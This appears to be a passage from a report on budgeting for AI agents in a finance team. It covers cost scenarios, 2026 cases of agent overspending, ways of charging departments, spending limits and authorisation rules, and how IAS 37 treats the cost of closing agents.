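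The agents save the company a net €39,000 over three years. They free about 350 hours of staff time a month, worth €504,000 over that time at €40 an hour. They cost €753,000 in total, including €288,000 for checking. Clerks would have had to deal with the 2,000 difficult invoices anyway, so the company shouldn't count the checking as an extra cost of having agents, though it still has to set that money aside. Without the checking, the agents cost €465,000.

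That is a thin margin, and the budget leaves out the cost of failures. If the agents get 1.5% of the 8,000 simple invoices wrong each month and clerks would have got 1% wrong, the agents make 40 extra errors a month. At an average loss of €50 each, these errors cost €72,000 over three years and turn the gain into a loss. But if a clerk's hour is worth €48, the gain before failures is about €140,000. The freed hours are worth this much only if the company leaves vacancies unfilled or finds other useful work for people.

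### If usage doubles or the agents close early

The agents might use twice as many tokens on the same invoices, perhaps because a new version reads more documents before deciding. If the whole cost of models and platform doubled, the three-year total would be €933,000, and the €39,000 gain would become a loss of €141,000.

If the number of invoices doubled instead, the number of cases that reach people would double too. Checking would cost another €288,000, bringing the total to €1,221,000, although the agents would also save more time. A company that increased only the model budget would leave its approvers with half as much time for each case.

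Falling prices may not help much. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites the consultancy Bain's finding that token costs halved between December 2024 and 2025, while the number of tokens companies used grew by 450%. Together, those changes would make a bill 2.75 times as large:

0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75

Running costs have risen partly because agents have become more complicated. EY gives the example of a customer-service chat that cost $0.04 three years ago and may now cost $1.20, because an agent plans, uses tools and calls on other agents. EY bases this on deployments it has observed but gives no details. The newer system does more work for each question, so the example doesn't show that the same answer now costs 30 times as much.

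Prices could rise as well. Dawn's *Expensive AI binge leaves companies balking at soaring bills* (2026) describes how AI companies kept prices very low to attract customers. Basing a three-year plan on today's prices is therefore risky, even if the agents' workload doesn't change.

Now suppose the company closes all three agents after one year. It would have spent:

€120,000 + €201,000 + €30,000 = €351,000

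This is 47% of the three-year cost for a third of the work. Again leaving out checking, the agents would have cost €255,000 and saved €168,000. The company shouldn't keep them just to recover the build cost, because that money is already spent. It should compare the next year's savings with the next year's costs. If the agents work as planned, each further year saves €168,000 and costs €105,000 besides checking, so they are worth keeping. They aren't worth keeping if they save only half that amount, which is less than they cost to run.

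The €30,000 for closure covers the shutdown, including the rehearsal, the removal of access and the work on records, but not the handling of invoices that come back to the team. Without a script to process the easy ones, the team would be 450 hours short each month, which would cost €18,000 to cover at €40 an hour. Two months of this would cost more than the closure budget, so the plan should include money for the script or for temporary staff.

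### Agent spending that went over budget in 2026

The case most like the invented team's matching agent is an Amazon project that used Anthropic's Claude to match information about authors with product listings. The project ran 860% over budget for five months before anyone noticed, and then failed, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026), which draws on internal discussions reviewed by the Financial Times.

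An overrun of 860% implies an original budget of about $188,000. An automatic limit at twice that amount would have stopped the project at around $375,000. Two other Amazon projects had smaller overruns, with about $541,000 in unexpected costs for a financial auditing tool and $134,000 for a project to speed up deliveries. The delivery project's overrun took more than two weeks to catch.

The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* (2026) explains why nobody noticed the problem sooner. Faulty code usually crashes, but a badly configured AI job can keep running and sending requests, and the bill comes monthly. Amazon objected that these were small, isolated examples, which is fair given its quarterly revenue of more than $180 billion. Even so, its engineers are building automatic spending limits.

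Uber's overspending came from staff using coding agents. The company had encouraged them with a leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used AI tools. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Uber had used up its 2026 budget for those tools in four months. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the extra use with more useful features for customers.

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). In August its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, announced that four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen. Uber had changed the default model, reused more of the text it had already sent to models, and let engineers see what they were spending. Naga said Uber hadn't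 achieved this by restricting access, which is hard to reconcile with the $1,500 limit. He also didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before, as Rogelberg points out, so its total bill may not have fallen.

Much smaller companies have the same problem. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered within a weekend that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens.

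The most dramatic figure is also the least reliable. A June article by Fortune (2026) repeats a consultant's claim that a client spent half a billion dollars in one month because it set no limits on employees' use of AI. The article doesn't name the client, and the claim seems to rest on the consultant's word alone.

*AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by the software company Cloudera, which found that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans this year because of token costs. This is far above the "nearly half" in KPMG's survey, but a company that only switched to a cheaper model might count as having redesigned its plans. Cloudera sells data and AI software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

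Almost all of these reports are about token costs, because suppliers eventually bill for them. A company that skips its agents' reviews saves money at first, so it won't appear in a story about overspending. The cases are good evidence for spending limits, but they provide very little evidence about the other three-quarters of the invented team's budget.

### Which department should pay

| Way of paying | Advantage | How it can fail |
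|---|---|---|
| Central budget | Reviews continue even if one department is short of money | The department gets its agents free and has no reason to give one up |
| Charges to the department that benefits | Its manager sees the costs beside the savings | She may cut checking to meet her own budget |
| Reserve filled monthly | Money for closure exists after the project team has gone | It may be too small if the agent closes early, or someone may spend it |

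A combination seems best for the invented team. The finance department would pay about €15,100 a month for the models, checking and changes. The central budget would pay about €1,700 a month for reviews, so that a manager who wants to keep an agent can't save money by weakening its review. The closure reserve would receive €833 a month, which is €30,000 spread over 36 months.

This reserve fills too slowly to cover an early closure. After one year it holds €10,000, leaving the company €20,000 short. The company could instead pay in €2,500 a month for the first year, or have the central budget guarantee the difference. Only the finance director should be able to release the money, because it will be very tempting to spend an untouched €25,000 in a bad quarter.

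The charges also need to be fair. Finance controls how many invoices the agents receive, but IT chooses the model and its settings. IT could therefore charge finance €0.50 per invoice, fixed for the year. Finance would pay more if it sent more invoices, while IT would bear the cost of a badly configured agent and so have good reason to configure the agents well.

EY would put all seven costs under one executive, with a title such as "Head of Agent Economics". That may suit a bank with hundreds of agents, but a company with three could ask someone in finance to add up the costs once a month.

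### No money, no live authority

A company can enforce the plan with a rule that no agent gets authority to do live work until it has an accountable owner and money for its reviews and closure. For the invented team, this means €20,000 for the first year's reviews and a guarantee for the full €30,000. Someone from finance would sign the authorisation record alongside the owner and the risk owner.

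The record should also state when the agent's funding ends. The agent's authority would end on that date unless somebody renewed the funding. The owner would get a warning 90 days before, in time for a planned closure. Under this rule, the matching agent couldn't have kept running after its project ended unless someone had decided to pay for it.

EY recommends automatic limits on spending and on the number of model calls for each agent, workflow and business unit. These limits need to be set carefully, because stopping the team's agents sends about 400 invoices a day back to clerks. The budget allows about €250 per working day for models and platform, but if half the month's invoices arrive in the last five working days, the cost could reach €500 on each of those days. The team might therefore alert the owner when a day's spending reaches €600 and stop the agents at €1,000. With only a monthly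 limit, a fault on the first day could use up the whole month's money before anyone looked.

### Leaving room for cheap experiments

One objection is that this rule would stop small experiments. A clerk with an idea for an agent won't ask three people to sign a budget, so she will either give up or build it secretly. In *Our AI agent experience*, Cohen (2026) goes further and argues against rationing employees' AI use at all, because a company that overspends can recover the next quarter, but one that is left behind can't. Cohen isn't neutral, since he runs a business called AI Economics.

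Small overspends are easy to recover from, and a €30 token bill doesn't justify a meeting. But more than money is at stake when an agent can pay suppliers or make promises to them. A company can't recover a payment to a fraudster by spending less next quarter.

The release rule should therefore depend on what the agent can do. A lighter version could cover any agent that has one user, who checks every result, and that only reads information that isn't confidential or personal. Each agent would need a named owner and one line in the register. Software would cap its spending at €50 a month and switch it off after 90 days unless the owner renewed it. It would need no separate budget for reviews or closure, because the user already checks the work and nobody else depends on it.

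Forty such experiments could cost at most €6,000 over 90 days. If each needed a full plan that took staff ten hours to write, the plans alone would cost €16,000. The clerk's agent for finding suppliers' addresses would qualify for the lighter rule, at least until the whole team started using it.

### Why the closure cost doesn't appear in the accounts

Companies in some other industries have to account for closure costs long before they pay them. When an oil company builds an offshore rig that its licence obliges it to remove, it immediately records a liability for the removal, often called an asset-retirement obligation. A company usually can't do the same for the €30,000 it expects to spend on retiring its agents.

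The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the accounting rules that companies in many countries follow. One of these, *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37), covers provisions, which are liabilities whose timing or amount is uncertain. A company must record a provision when a past event has left it with a present obligation, it will probably have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably.

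An internal plan to retire agents does not normally create an obligation under IAS 37, because an obligation must be owed to somebody else and the company must have no realistic way to avoid it. Nobody outside the company can make it spend €30,000 on an orderly closure, and the company could change the plan or keep the agents for another five years.

The IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets Illustrative Examples* show how strict this test is. In the oil-rig example, 90% of the eventual cost comes from removing the rig and repairing the damage from building it, so the company records that part once the rig is built. The other 10% comes from repairing damage caused by extracting oil, which the company records only as the extraction happens.

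Other examples are closer to the agents' case. A furnace needs a new lining every five years, but its owner records no provision because it could stop using the furnace. An airline records none for legally required overhauls because it could sell the aircraft. By the same reasoning, the €25,000 a year for changing the agents isn't a provision, even though a supplier is almost certain to withdraw the model eventually.

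A closure plan can become an obligation once the company tells people about it. For example, a board decides on 12 December to close a division. If the company has told nobody affected and taken no other steps by the end of the year, it records no closing cost. If it has agreed a detailed plan, written to customers and sent redundancy notices to staff by then, it records the cost.

Contracts can create obligations too. Suppose the company had signed a non-cancellable three-year platform contract at €20,000 a year, and closed the agents after one year. It would still owe €40,000 for a service it no longer used. Its accountants would have to consider whether the contract was "onerous" under IAS 37, meaning that its unavoidable costs exceed its benefits. A promise to delete a customer's data when an agent closes might also create an obligation.

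The monthly €833 is therefore only an entry in the company's internal budget. Setting it aside doesn't create a liability or reduce reported profit. A company could have 500 agents and no money to close any of them, and its published accounts might not show this. Directors would have to ask for the life-cycle plans to find out.

The IASB is revising IAS 37 and was still discussing the amendments on 18 November (IASB, 2026). Forvis Mazars' *Targeted improvements to IAS 37* explains that companies would record some provisions earlier, such as those for certain taxes on revenue. The changes probably wouldn't affect an internal plan to retire software, because a provision would still require an obligation to someone else.
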